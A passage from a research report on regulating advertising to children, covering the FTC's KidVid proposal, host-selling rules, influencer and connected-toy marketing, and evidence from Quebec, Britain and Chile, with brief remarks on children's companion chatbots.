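Westen says that KidVid ended "primarily for political reasons", though the practical problems were real. MacLeod and colleagues put more weight on the practical problems, and describe the decision as a finding that the ban's costs clearly outweighed its benefits. They add that the staff never called the ban unconstitutional. In 1976 the US Supreme Court had given some protection to commercial speech (speech that mainly proposes a transaction), though the state may regulate it more freely than other speech. The KidVid staff did not think this protection prevented restrictions on advertising to children. But they rejected the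 ban in 1981 partly because it would have suppressed many messages to stop a few, and a court might have reasoned the same way.

Quebec had solved some of these problems the year before. Its courts had a test for whether a commercial was directed at children, and because the law protected everyone under 13, it mattered little that five-year-olds and nine-year-olds like the same cartoons. The FTC staff could not easily do the same, because their evidence of incapacity covered children only up to age six and they had to justify any rule on the record before them. Quebec's legislature had more freedom to set a higher age limit. The staff's report is therefore good evidence that an agency could not design a workable ban for children under seven given the television of 1981, but much weaker evidence that no ban could work.

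The audience figures are also out of date, although Beales saw little reason in 2004 to think they had changed much. An FTC study of children's viewing that year found that about a third of the television advertising they saw, and half of the food advertising, came from programmes where children were at least half of the audience. These figures include children older than six, so they do not directly contradict the 1981 report, but they suggest that a ban with a higher age limit would have kept many more commercials from children than the one the staff rejected. A chatbot usually replies to one person at a time, so a company that knows the person's age largely avoids the problem of a mixed audience.

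The disagreement about parents is harder to settle with data. Beales argued that a parent in 2004 could choose commercial-free channels, put on videotapes or DVDs, or record programmes and skip the commercials, and that the FTC did best when it dealt with what parents could not control. Westen, responding to an older version of this argument, said it treats deceiving a child as acceptable as long as the child has a parent. Parents can reduce the number of commercials a child sees, but failing to do so does not give advertisers permission to mislead the child.

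### Limits on minutes

In 1984 the FCC dropped its 1974 limits on advertising time in children's programmes, and in 1989 the U.S. Congress took up a bill to restore them. The bill became the Children's Television Act of 1990, which limits advertising in these programmes to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays. The weekend limit is one minute higher than the FCC's 1974 limit.

The Act is much more practical to enforce than the KidVid proposals because anyone with a recording and a stopwatch can check whether a station has complied, without deciding what a five-year-old understands or what an advertiser intended. But it does little about the problem the FTC staff had identified. Twelve minutes is enough for 24 thirty-second commercials, and limiting the number does not help a child who cannot recognise a commercial's purpose to judge the ones that remain.

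The Act's reach is also limited, because children watch many programmes not made for them. The FTC found that more than half of the advertisements children saw in 2004 appeared between four in the afternoon and midnight, and fewer than 5 percent on Saturday mornings. The Act does not cover online video at all. Campbell examined YouTube Kids, an app for children of five and under, and found that many of its videos, including ones in which presenters unwrap toys, would break the FCC's rules if a television channel showed them.

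### Self-regulation

The advertising industry already had a system of self-regulation when the FTC proposed the ban. BBB National Programs' *The Evolution of CARU* says that the industry set up the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) in the early 1970s, when critics were demanding strict rules or a ban and the FTC had begun a process to draft a code. BBB National Programs runs CARU, so it has no reason to exaggerate the role of outside pressure. Broadcasters had also tightened their own code in 1971 and 1972. In *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court suggested that they may have done so because they feared the FCC would adopt the campaigners' proposals.

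Under CARU's guidelines, companies advertising to children under 12 should not exploit children's credulity or advertise unsuitable products to them, and should remember that children may copy what they see. According to Beales, CARU was handling more than 100 formal and informal cases and inquiries a year in 2004, about 8 percent of them on food. Beales considers self-regulation more flexible than law because an industry body does not have to satisfy the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

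This is an advantage when the complaint is that a commercial makes a toy look better than it is. It is less useful against the FTC staff's main concern, because the guidelines rest on the assumption that companies may advertise to young children. A large caseload also shows only that CARU is active, not how many bad advertisements it misses or whether children are any less misled.

The best evidence that self-regulation can change what companies do comes from the alcohol industry. The industry's code barred companies from advertising where at least half of the audience was under 21. The FTC found in 1999 that only half of the companies complied, and recommended better enforcement. When it checked again in 2003, compliance was 99 percent. The companies knew that the FTC was watching and that Congress had asked for the reports, so the improvement can't be credited to the code alone. The standard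 was also easy to meet, since a programme with a large teenage audience may have an even larger adult one.

Food companies later made separate promises about advertising to children. Next TV's *FTC Studies Food, Beverage Marketing to Kids* reported that only 14 companies had joined at one point and that the FTC urged the rest to join. In a later review, the FTC praised the industry's progress. The campaign group Fairplay disputed this using the agency's own figures. Spending on marketing to children had fallen by 19.5 percent over a few years, but spending on digital and other new media had risen by half. Online advertising generally costs less than television, so lower spending does not necessarily mean children saw fewer advertisements.

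## How have regulators treated selling by a character the child trusts?

In 1974 the FCC told American television stations that characters in children's programmes must not sell products to the children watching, and that policy is still in force. For newer media, such as online videos and talking toys, regulators have mostly relied on general laws against hidden advertising and on voluntary guidance, which do less to address the child's trust in the character.

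### The 1974 policy

According to Kunkel, the host of a show in the early years of television might deliver the sponsor's message in the middle of the show, without a camera cut. In 1970, Action for Children's Television petitioned the FCC to stop performers in children's programmes from mentioning brand names and to have the commercials removed. The FCC kept the commercials but adopted three policies to separate them from the programmes.

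To separate commercials from programmes, the FCC required stations to mark the start and end of each break, for example by announcing that the show would return after the messages. It reasoned that young children have trouble telling the two apart.

The FCC did not allow host-selling, in which a character or presenter sells products during their own programme or in the breaks next to it. It thought that host-selling made commercials even harder for children to recognise and took unfair advantage of their trust, because a child is likely to take a favourite host's sales message as advice from a friend. The argument about trust does not depend on confusion, since a nine-year-old may know that a presenter is selling something and still believe the presenter.

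The policy is narrower than the argument about trust would suggest. Fred Flintstone could not advertise cereal during *The Flintstones*, but he could do so an hour later during another cartoon, to many of the same children.

**Programmes that are themselves advertisements.** In 1969 the FCC objected to *Hot Wheels*, a cartoon built around Mattel's toy cars. It said the show gave Mattel more promotion than the station had logged as advertising, and put selling toys ahead of serving the audience. The FCC's 1974 policy also discouraged stations from promoting products inside the story. The FCC dropped its restrictions on such programmes in 1984, and cartoons based on toys multiplied. After the Children's Television Act of 1990, it adopted a much weaker rule, which treats a programme as a commercial only if commercials for the related product run during it. A cartoon about a line of toys is therefore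 acceptable if the commercials for those toys run at another time.

The broadcasters' own code also prohibited host-selling, until an antitrust case forced the industry to drop its advertising rules. In 1984 Kunkel believed that stations had become free to use host-selling and reported that some were doing so, though the three national networks kept their own bans. The FCC's policy outlasted the code, and the agency later extended its rules to the web. In 2004 it decided that a website address shown during a children's programme would count as advertising unless the site had substantial non-commercial content and was not mainly for selling. It also objected to showing the address of a site where the programme's characters sold products.

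### Do trusted characters sell better?

*Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (Kunkel, 1988) reports the main experiment on host-selling. In Los Angeles, 152 children watched an eleven-minute cartoon, either *The Flintstones* or *The Smurfs*, followed by a thirty-second commercial in which characters from one of these shows promoted a sugary cereal. About half of the children saw the same characters in both, and the rest saw a commercial with characters from the other show. Each child then retold the story using five pictures, one of which came from the commercial. An interviewer then held up that picture and asked whether it was part of the show, a commercial or something else.

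| | Ages 4–5, different characters | Ages 4–5, same characters | Ages 7–8, different characters | Ages 7–8, same characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the commercial out of the story | 31% | 24% | 64% | 42% |
| Identified the commercial when asked | 91% | 76% | 97% | 85% |
| Liking for the cereal (out of 5) | 4.94 | 4.57 | 4.23 | 4.61 |
| Willingness to ask their mother for it (out of 4) | 3.82 | 3.68 | 3.18 | 3.66 |

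Host-selling made it harder for children in both age groups to recognise the commercial, though Kunkel had expected it to confuse only the younger ones. The seven- and eight-year-olds still recognised the commercial more often than the younger children did, but host-selling lowered their scores about as much as the younger children's on one measure and more on the other. With host-selling, the older children also liked the cereal more and were more willing to ask for it. The younger children showed no such increase, but they gave the cereal almost the highest possible score even without host-selling, so the experiment could hardly have detected one.

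Host-selling made little difference when the children chose between three cereals. It also did not change how well they understood what the commercial wanted them to do. The interviewers knew which tape each child had seen, and this could have influenced the answers.

Kunkel could not tell whether the older children liked the cereal more because they were confused or for some other reason. An earlier experiment by Atkin suggests that the effect may not depend on confusion. Children aged three to seven wanted the Flintstones' cereal more when its commercial ran during a Flintstones cartoon than when it ran during Bugs Bunny, although they were no more likely to mistake the commercial for part of the show. This fits both the FCC's argument about trust and the simpler explanation that watching Fred Flintstone makes children more interested in anything to do with him.

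Kunkel's data also give some support to the FCC's concern about programmes that work as advertisements. Of the 17 younger children who saw the Smurfs cartoon followed by the Flintstones commercial, eight chose the Smurfs' cereal and seven chose the one in the commercial. The group was very small, and the Smurfs may have been more popular with children that age.

Later researchers mostly studied characters on food packages. In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences*, Roberto, Baik and colleagues (2010) gave three pairs of identical foods to 40 children aged four to six. The packages in each pair were also identical, except that one had a sticker of Scooby-Doo, Dora the Explorer or Shrek. These are licensed characters, which food companies pay to borrow from films or television shows. For graham crackers, 55 percent of the children said the ones with the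 sticker tasted better, and 7.5 percent preferred the taste of the others. When asked to choose a snack, 87.5 percent picked the crackers with the sticker, compared with 85 percent for gummy fruit snacks and 72.5 percent for carrots. The difference in taste ratings for carrots was not quite statistically significant.

Some children who thought the two foods tasted the same evidently still chose the one with the sticker. A small child choosing between identical snacks may just want the picture of Scooby-Doo. Roberto and colleagues also acknowledge that the person running the test knew what it was meant to show. They found no link between how much children liked a character and how strongly it affected them, but nearly all the characters were popular, so the study provides little evidence on this question.

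A systematic review supports a smaller effect. *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2022) pooled five studies in which children rated unhealthy foods from packages with and without a character. Characters raised the ratings by 0.27 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42), so the average child who saw a character would like the food better than about 61 percent of children who saw none. The estimate for licensed characters alone was similar, at 0.25, but it came from only three studies with differing results and was not statistically significant. Findings on how much children ate were mixed.

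Two studies in the review are more relevant to trust because they compared familiar characters with unfamiliar ones. In Belgium, 57 six- and seven-year-olds said they would eat and ask for chocolate and cookies more often when the picture showed Kabouter Plop, a gnome from children's television, than when it showed an unknown garden gnome. In the United States, children aged two to six preferred foods with a Sesame Street character to foods with a character they did not know. These results suggest that children respond to a character's familiarity as well as to a colourful picture, though familiarity is not the same as trust.

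The effect may also weaken with age. *The Power of Packaging*, another review, reports that cartoon characters made children like or want a product more in nine of thirteen studies, and five of those nine involved mainly younger children. In one of the exceptions, American children aged six to nine chose the packages without characters more often.

Several countries restrict characters in advertising for unhealthy food. The United Kingdom and Ireland restrict licensed characters but exempt those a company created for its own brand, such as Coco the Monkey, on the reasoning that these characters exist to sell the product. The exemption is hard to defend given the review by Packer and colleagues, in which brand characters worked about as well as licensed ones. Chile bans both kinds in all marketing of unhealthy food, including packaging.

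### From television hosts to influencers

An influencer is both the entertainer and the seller in a video, so a regulator cannot simply order the host to stay out of the commercial. European regulators have treated such videos mainly as a problem of hidden advertising.

Norwegian law requires advertisers to say clearly that something is marketing, unless this is clear from the context, but it prescribes no particular label for social media posts (Forbrukerrådet, 2026). Forbrukerrådet, Norway's publicly funded consumer council, has reported poor labelling by influencers to the consumer authority and is calling for stricter requirements.

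Denmark's consumer ombudsman advises influencers to begin a promotional post with the Danish words for "advertisement for", and has further rules for content directed at children and young people. According to Plesner's *The Consumer Ombudsman takes action against several influencers*, a law firm's summary, content counts as directed at young people if it features products that appeal to them, such as toys or candy, if it appears on a platform aimed at them, or if a significant share of the followers or viewers, typically more than 12 percent, are under 18. The 12 percent threshold resembles the 15 percent that Quebec's consumer agency used for television in 1980, but it also covers teenagers.

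Labelling rules address only one of the FCC's two reasons for banning host-selling. A label may help children recognise an advertisement, but it still lets influencers recommend products to children who trust them. On American children's television, host-selling is banned even if the presenter discloses it. This difference matters because the experiments on influencer videos suggest that children can know a favourite YouTuber is advertising and still be persuaded.

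The FTC's staff moved closer to the television approach in 2023, after a workshop the previous October. The FTC's *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media* advises companies not to blur advertising into children's content. It recommends separating the two clearly, with formatting and visual and spoken cues to tell children that an advertisement is coming. It also warns that disclosures are unlikely to work for younger children. The staff did not want to leave the problem to parents, who often do not know the apps their children use and cannot watch everything they watch.

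The campaign groups Fairplay (2023) and the Center for Digital Democracy welcomed the advice as a major shift by the agency. The advice changed what the FTC recommended but created no new legal duties. The Toy Association's *FTC Releases Staff Recommendations on 'Stealth Advertising'* (2023) pointed out that the commissioners had voted unanimously to release recommendations and had enacted no new policy. A binding rule would be hard to write because the argument about trust is easier to make as a claim of unfairness than of deception, and the limit Congress set in 1980 is an obstacle to a general rule on unfairness.

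### My Friend Cayla

My Friend Cayla was a talking doll for children aged four and over. It connected by Bluetooth to a phone or tablet app that used speech recognition to work out what the child had asked. The app then gave a scripted answer or looked one up on Wikipedia or a weather site. Toy stores in Norway sold the doll widely, and people had downloaded the Norwegian app from Google's store at least 10,000 times by late 2016.

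The Norwegian Consumer Council's *#Toyfail* (2016) examined the connected doll Cayla and two other connected toys. It found that Cayla's script included many references to Disney films and Nickelodeon cartoons. For example, the doll would tell a child how much it loved *The Little Mermaid*. ToyQuest, the company behind the app, had licensing agreements with both Disney and Nickelodeon. American consumer groups made a similar complaint to the FTC, and Fortune (2016) reported that dozens of Cayla's phrases mentioned Disney's films and theme parks.

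The nearest rule on American children's television would have been the ban on host-selling, under which a programme's presenter could not promote a film to the children watching. Putting the promotion into the presenter's ordinary conversation would also have broken the policy on separating advertising from programmes. European broadcasting law prohibits product placement in children's programmes. None of these rules covered a doll, because they apply to broadcasters and similar services.

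General consumer law did apply. In its *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016), the Norwegian Consumer Council asked the authorities whether Cayla's answers broke the children's provisions of Norway's Marketing Control Act, which covers marketing in any medium. Section 19 requires companies to take special care over children's inexperience and natural credulity, and section 20 prohibits directly urging children to buy things or to persuade their parents to buy them. Later guidance from the consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet (2022), deals with hidden marketing under section 19.

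Saying that one loves *The Little Mermaid* does not directly urge a child to buy anything, so hidden marketing was probably the stronger charge, though even that was uncertain. The council showed that the app's maker had a commercial relationship with Disney, but not that Disney had paid for the praise. Under a typical licence, the toy company instead pays to use a famous name. The council said only that the phrases could be marketing and "may well be in breach" of the rules, and it described product placement inside a child's play with a doll as more or less uncharted territory.

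Cayla lost much of its market for reasons other than advertising, which left open whether a doll may praise a business partner's films to a four-year-old. Anyone nearby with a phone could connect to the doll and listen or talk through it, and the app sent children's speech to an American company. Germany banned the doll as a spying device, and French authorities demanded information about the risks to children, according to the Consumer Federation of America. Target and Toys R Us stopped selling it in the United States. Walmart said it would stop too, but the doll stayed on its website until a consumer group drew attention to it, and Amazon kept selling it.

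### Separating the character from the sale

A ban on host-selling works only if a regulator can identify the product and remove the selling without removing the character. Both were possible with Fred Flintstone, who could stay in the cartoon while the cereal commercial moved to another time of day. Both were more or less possible with Cayla too. The council's consultants extracted the doll's phrases from the app, so an inspector could have read the whole script, and the maker could have deleted the lines about Disney while leaving the doll able to answer other questions, such as what the capital of Norway is.

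Hello Barbie, another of the toys the council examined, was a harder case. The doll talked about its friends and pets, which Mattel sold separately. The council noted this as possible product placement, but friends and pets were part of the Barbie line long before the doll could talk. If a regulator removed every mention of something Mattel sells, the child would still be playing with a Mattel product, and the doll would have very little to talk about.

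A companion chatbot that sells its own subscription raises the same difficulty, because the character is the product. When the chatbot tells a child that it will miss them, the sales message is part of the conversation and cannot be moved to another programme. Inspectors would also find a chatbot harder to check than Cayla, because a language model composes its replies and has no fixed list of phrases to read. A ban on host-selling may not apply when a chatbot influences a child's friendships or beliefs, because there may be no product involved.

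The American advertising industry has begun to address these relationships in its own guidance. In May 2024 its Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) warned companies that its guidelines apply to online advertising made with generative AI and directed at children under 13. CARU also prepared BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025) with a working group from the toy, game, food, streaming and other industries. *Generative AI & Kids* lists helping a child form a parasocial relationship with a chatbot or an imaginary character among the risks for companies that use AI in advertising to children, or that use chatbots and virtual influencers. It also mentions the risk that children will rely too much on the technology for advice and companionship.

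CARU advises companies to tell children clearly, and remind them regularly, that they are talking to an AI, not a real person. It also recommends turning off nudges and notifications and restricting targeted advertising. These precautions are sensible, but they omit television's rule, in place since 1974, that a character may not sell to its own young audience. Children who wanted Flintstones cereal presumably did not think Fred was a real person, so telling children that a chatbot isn't a real person may do little to weaken the effect of its recommendations.

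In a much more ambitious recommendation, CARU advises companies to avoid designing chatbots to mimic human interaction, and to consider whether their products replace it. Taken literally, this would rule out companion chatbots for children. The working group, whose members included people from Hasbro and Nickelodeon, probably did not mean to go that far. CARU presents the document as considerations and best practices, and says that it does not try to resolve every complex case.

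## How were the restrictions enforced, and what did they change?

Where researchers have checked, companies have mostly obeyed restrictions on advertising to children. The effect on how much advertising children saw has ranged from almost nothing in one British study to a fall of nearly three-quarters in Chile. Families may also have bought less of the products whose advertising was restricted, but the evidence for that is weaker.

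Each of these outcomes can change without the next one changing. Television channels can keep snack commercials out of every cartoon while children still see them during soap operas. Children can also see fewer snack commercials but eat as many snacks as before, if their parents keep buying the same ones out of habit.

### How Quebec enforces its ban

The Office de la protection du consommateur, Quebec's consumer agency, enforces the province's ban on advertising to children under 13. According to its submission to a parliamentary commission on young people and screens, *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025), many cases start with a complaint from a consumer or a campaign group, though the Office can also act on its own initiative. The mildest step is a reminder, in which the Office asks the company to comply and explain how it will. A formal notice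 of non-compliance warns of prosecution and stays on the company's entry in a public register for three years. The Office's president can also impose an administrative fine, accept a binding promise from the company or ask a court for an injunction.

The Office can also have a company prosecuted. Since 5 January 2025, the maximum fine has been $87,500 for an individual and $175,000 for a company, though in some situations a company's fine can reach 5 percent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year. The turnover rule matters most for multinationals, since $175,000 is small compared with the cost of a national advertising campaign.

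The Office de la protection du consommateur (2022) released the charges from six prosecutions between 2009 and 2015, in reply to someone who had asked for them by name. They concerned a website for General Mills' Lucky Charms cereal, toys given away by Burger King, a muffin promotion by Saputo, Rice Krispies colouring and craft activities from Kellogg's, a McDonald's television commercial and a Coca-Cola sponsorship. These cases show that the Office has used the law well beyond television, but they can't show how often it prosecutes, because the requester chose them.

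The Coca-Cola case began in 2013, when Coalition Poids, a Quebec group that campaigns on obesity, complained about a water game at La Ronde, an amusement park in Montreal. The game promoted Fanta, a Coca-Cola soft drink, and showed childlike characters drinking it. Coca-Cola admitted the offence in October 2015, according to Coalition Poids (2015). By then, a child who played there at age eleven in 2013 would have been too old for the law to protect.

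The Office finds online advertising harder to police. A web page may show different advertisements to each visitor, so an inspector may never see the one a child saw. Foreign companies may also refuse to hand over evidence. The ban can still apply to them if they have a "real and substantial" connection with Quebec, for example because they advertise there.

### Did the ban change what Quebec's children saw?

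The Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children reported that the toy companies Tonka and Hasbro had cut or stopped their advertising in Quebec, and put the total loss at about $8.2 million a year. Children still saw many commercials. In 1982, French-speaking children in Montreal spent only 31 percent of their viewing time on children's programmes and 55 percent on programmes for all ages, which carried ordinary advertising.

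A later comparison suggests that the law changed the kind of food advertising children saw more than the amount. Kent, Wanless and Dubois (2009), in *Food marketing on children's television in two different policy environments*, had 428 children aged ten to twelve in Ontario and Quebec keep a diary of their television viewing for a week, and recorded 32 stations over the same days. The children's favourite programmes carried food marketing at similar rates in both provinces, but less of the marketing that French-speaking Quebec children saw was aimed at children. This roughly matches the statute, which restricts only advertising directed at children.

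The ban may also have some effect online. In *Examining differences in exposure to digital marketing of unhealthy foods*, a 2025 survey of 968 young Canadians, Quebec children had about half the odds of Ontario children of reporting more frequent marketing of sugary drinks. They also had lower odds for sugary cereals and salty snacks, while the two groups reported similar amounts of marketing for fruit and vegetables.

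But Quebec's adolescents also reported less marketing of sugary drinks and cereals than Ontario's, even though the ban covers only children under 13. Perhaps the law leads companies to run fewer youth campaigns in Quebec, so teenagers see less marketing too. Companies may also advertise these products less in French, in which case the gap would exist without the law. The survey relied on what young people remembered, and they probably left out some of the marketing they saw.

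### Did it change what families bought?

In 1985 the committee thought there was no way to tell what the restrictions had changed. It had only a few sales figures from an advertisers' association, and they conflicted. Between 1979 and 1983, sales of instant soft drinks per person fell by 13 percent in Quebec but rose by 4 percent in Canada as a whole. Sales of presweetened cereals rose by 17 percent in Quebec and fell slightly in Canada, and the advertisers could not explain why.

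Two academic studies used better comparisons. Goldberg's *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children* (1990) compared English- and French-speaking children in Montreal. Both groups lived under the same law, but the English-speaking children watched more American television, which Quebec could not regulate, and so saw many more commercials for toys and cereals. The Christian Science Monitor's *Quebec Ban Limits Ads for Children* reported at the time that the study found the English-speaking children had more children's cereals at home and knew much more about the toys that manufacturers were promoting.

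English- and French-speaking families differed in more than television, and may have eaten different breakfasts long before the ban. Goldberg therefore also measured how much American children's television each child watched, and found that children who watched more of it had more of the advertised cereals at home. This makes advertising a more likely explanation, but parents who let their children watch a lot of American cartoons may also be more willing to buy them sugary cereal.

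Dhar and Baylis (2011), in *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*, used triple differences to study household spending from 1984 to 1992. The ban should mainly have affected French-speaking families with children in Quebec. They used households without children to measure how tastes in Quebec and Ontario differed regardless of the ban. Comparing English-speaking households, who could see American commercials, helped them separate the law's effect from other effects of living in Quebec. After subtracting these differences, they found that the affected families were 13 percent less likely to buy fast food in a given week, but those who did buy it spent about as much as before. They estimated that the ban reduced spending on fast food by US$88 million a year.

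This is probably the best evidence that a ban on advertising to children changed behaviour. Its main weakness is that the data start four years after the ban took effect, so they can't show that the gap opened when the commercials stopped. If French-speaking parents had always been less likely than other parents to take their children out for hamburgers, that difference would look like an effect of the law.

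Any drop in purchases may not be due only to children wanting less. Clark (2007), in *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry*, found that children's cereals cost more in Quebec than in provinces that allowed advertising to children. Clark's explanation was that the ban weakened competition by keeping companies from telling customers about their products. Higher prices could also discourage parents from buying, and parents who still buy pay more.

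### Britain's limits of 2007

Britain restricted advertising to children only for certain products. In April 2007 its communications regulator, Ofcom, began phasing in limits on television advertising for food and drink high in fat, salt or sugar. By January 2009 companies could not advertise these products on children's channels, or in or around other programmes that appealed particularly to children aged four to fifteen. Ofcom's *Changes in the nature and balance of television food advertising to children* (2008) states that the aim was to reduce children's exposure to the advertising, and so the opportunities to persuade them to ask for these foods and eat them.

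Compliance was almost perfect. Adams, Tyrrell and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Restrictions on Television Food Advertising to Children*, examined every commercial available in one English region during a week in July 2009. In the restricted slots, they found only one commercial that broke the rules. It aired once, and very few people saw it. They left out commercials whose exact product they could not identify, so they may have missed other violations.

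The evaluations reached different results on exposure. Ofcom reported that children saw 37 percent fewer of these commercials in 2009 than in 2005, compared with the 41 percent fall it had forecast. Just Food, a trade publication, reported that the fall was 52 percent for children aged four to nine but only 22 percent for those aged ten to fifteen. Adams and colleagues measured the share of children's advertising viewing that was for unhealthy food, which was 6.1 percent in a week of October 2006 and 7.0 percent in July 2009. They reported no statistically significant change, although their odds ratio of 1.05 is smaller than the percentages imply. Among viewers of all ages, the share rose from 5.7 to 8.7 percent.

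Both results could be right, because a share can stay the same while the number of commercials falls. The starting points also differed. Ofcom had consulted on the restrictions in spring 2006, so some companies may already have cut back by October, when Adams and colleagues began. Their study is limited because it compared one autumn week with one summer week, and they had to estimate the nutritional content for nearly half of the food commercials. They objected that Ofcom had classified foods by different methods before and after the change, without using nutritional data for each product.

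The split by age in Ofcom's figures is plausible whichever total is right, because young children watch more children's television, where the rules applied, while older ones watch more of the programmes adults watch. University of Liverpool researchers also found only a slight drop in unhealthy food advertising on the 13 channels most popular with children, according to Medical Xpress (2012). But they compared February 2008 with February 2010, and the first phase of the rules was already in force by February 2008.

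British children later saw fewer television commercials for food and soft drinks. The average fell from 35.5 a week in 2008 to 17.8 in 2018, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. This may show that the industry's self-regulation succeeded, as the firm suggested, but children were also watching less television. The ASA, which regulates British advertising, reported in 2019 that children's exposure to television advertising for alcohol had more than halved over the same ten years.

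### Why an audience threshold misses so much

Ofcom used an index to decide which programmes appealed particularly to children. A programme counted if children's share of the audience was at least 120 percent of their share of the population. Children aged four to fifteen were roughly 15 percent of the population, so the threshold was about 18 percent of the audience.

A rule like this depends on the proportion of children in the audience, not the number. Suppose a company shows the same snack commercial once during a cartoon and once during a family talent show, and the law restricts such advertising during programmes where children make up at least 20 percent of the audience. The law would restrict each showing only if children reached that share of the programme's audience, however many were watching.

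| | Cartoon | Talent show |
|---|---|---|
| All viewers | 200,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Children watching | 160,000 | 600,000 |
| Children's share of the audience | 80% | 12% |
| Restricted? | Yes | No |

Before the rule, children see the commercial 760,000 times in total. Even if every company and channel obeys, the rule removes only the 160,000 viewings during the cartoon, or 21 percent. If the company moves its cartoon slot to a second break in the talent show, children see the commercial 1.2 million times, 58 percent more than before the rule. The second slot would cost far more than the cartoon slot did, so few companies would switch completely, but a company that also wants to reach parents might find it worth the money.

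These numbers are invented, but FTC staff had met a version of the problem in 1981. In the British debate, The Drum (2006) quoted an advertising buyer who said that more children watched *Coronation Street*, an evening soap opera, than any programme on the children's channels. The buyer also said that the rules had spared the adult audiences that the big broadcasters cared about most. Ofcom had done this deliberately, because it wanted to intrude on adult viewing as little as possible and the programmes with the most child viewers often had very large adult audiences too. It acknowledged in its impact assessment that the index was not a way to find those programmes.

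Lowering the threshold would cover more family programmes, but the lower it went, the more it would burden broadcasters and adult viewers. Quebec's consumer agency partly avoids this trade-off by applying a 5 percent limit to commercials aimed mainly at children. This limit would keep those commercials out of the talent show but still allow sober ones addressed to adults.

### Chile's restrictions in two stages

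Chile first restricted food advertising by audience and later added a limit by time of day, so the two approaches can be compared. Its law covers products above set limits for calories, sugar, salt or saturated fat. From June 2016, companies could not advertise these products in programmes made for children under 14, or in any programme where children made up at least 20 percent of the audience. They also could not use cartoon characters, toys, child actors or similar appeals to children in any advertising for these products. From June 2018, the law banned all television advertising for these products between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.

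Dillman Carpentier, Mediano Stoltze and colleagues (*Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, 2023) analysed two weeks of television a year from 2016 to 2019 on eight channels popular with young people. They used audience ratings to estimate how many of the commercials children aged four to twelve saw. Compared with 2016, children's exposure to commercials for the restricted products was 57 percent lower after the first stage and 73 percent lower after the second. The average child saw about three of these commercials a day in 2016 and fewer than one by 2019.

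Before the law, only 30 percent of this exposure came from programmes that attracted children. A threshold that only removed the advertising from those programmes could therefore have cut exposure by at most 30 percent, but exposure fell by almost twice that much after the first stage. Over the whole period, programmes that attracted children account for less than two-fifths of the total decline, and the rest occurred in programmes that the threshold never covered.

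One likely reason is the ban on appealing to children in any programme, because companies could no longer run cartoon-filled commercials during adult shows. The law also introduced black warning labels on packages, and companies may not have wanted to advertise products that carried them. It also helped that the audience for children's programmes shrank during these years. The study had no comparison country, so it can't be used to tell how much each of these contributed.

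The daytime ban seems to have closed gaps that the first stage had left. In the second year of the first stage, commercials for restricted products that used appeals to children became more common again, mainly in programmes that did not count as attracting children. After the daytime ban, their number halved. The number of commercials for restricted products shown between 10 p.m. and midnight was also 56 percent lower in 2019 than in 2016, so companies did not simply move them to the late evening.

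Dillman Carpentier and colleagues still found 540 such commercials a week during the banned hours in 2019, down from 1,593 in 2016. Some of the 2019 commercials were legal, because the study used the law's final nutrient limits, which were stricter than those in force at the time. Soft drinks almost disappeared from this advertising, while fast food's share grew from about a tenth to nearly a third. Much of the fast food advertising came from delivery services that showed food from many restaurants.

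The advertising rules' effect on Chilean diets is less clear. *The Impact of Mandatory Food-Marketing Regulations on Purchase and Exposure*, a review of such laws, reports that households bought 10 percent less sugar, 5 percent less sodium and 4 percent fewer calories after the law took effect. But according to *An evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising*, the advertising limits began at the same time as the warning labels and a ban on selling the products in schools. Households may have changed what they bought because of the black labels on the front of packages rather than the advertising limits.

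*TV advertising and dietary intake in adolescents* tried to isolate the effect of advertising by tracking what adolescents watched and ate. They saw much less television advertising for the restricted foods after the first stage, but the study found no evidence that this explained changes in their diets. Only those who had seen relatively little of this advertising to begin with ate less of the restricted foods afterwards. If fewer commercials had caused the change, we would expect the biggest change in those who had seen the most. The study covered only the first year, and only teenagers, so younger children may have responded differently.

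### Britain's rules since January 2026

The British government also decided to restrict advertising by time of day. In a 2021 assessment, it noted that nearly 60 percent of food commercials on four large channels between 6 and 9 p.m., when children's viewing peaked, were for unhealthy products. It planned to ban television advertising for these products before 9 p.m., and paid online advertising for them at any hour, from the end of 2022. After several delays, the rules took effect on 5 January 2026. They also cover UK-regulated on-demand services.

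Limiting advertisements to certain hours works poorly online, where a child can watch a video at any time, so the online rule has no permitted hours. It also applies without anyone having to guess whether a user is a child. This removes the problem of mixed audiences, but adults lose these advertisements too.

The exemptions are considerable. Small and medium-sized businesses may go on advertising, an exemption the UK government had planned from the start. The online rule applies only to paid advertising, so a company may still promote a chocolate bar on its own website and social media accounts. The rules don't cover radio, podcasts, packaging or posters. A late addition exempted brand advertising, so a burger chain can use its name, logo and jingle in an advert at six in the evening as long as viewers can't identify a particular less healthy product.

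The brand exemption may turn out to matter most. The government justified it by arguing that the law targets unhealthy products, and a company that sells burgers may also sell salads. But children who know the chain will probably think of burgers, and in the packaging experiments a company's own cartoon character made food more appealing by about as much as a borrowed one did. The Chilean evaluation doesn't show how much brand advertising to expect, because it did not count commercials that showed no product.

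### Where the advertising went

Some of what people call evasion is legal and was predictable, such as the foreign commercials that still reached children in Sweden and Quebec. Dhar and Baylis thought Quebec's ban worked best for families whose language kept them away from foreign channels. A ban in a small country that shares a language with a large neighbour would presumably do less.

Companies can also keep the same audience and change the technique. After the 2007 rules, British food companies used cartoon characters and similar devices less, but celebrity endorsements continued, according to FoodNavigator's *Children seeing fewer 'high fat' food adverts, says UK watchdog* (2010). Footballers may appeal to an eleven-year-old at least as much as a cartoon tiger does, and they are harder to classify as marketing to children because adults like them too.

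Restrictions often don't cover packaging. Quebec's regulations exempt it, so a cereal box can carry a cartoon character that would be illegal in a commercial for the same cereal. Chile restricts characters on packages, and the share of breakfast cereals that used one fell from 30 to 21 percent, though the change was not quite statistically significant.

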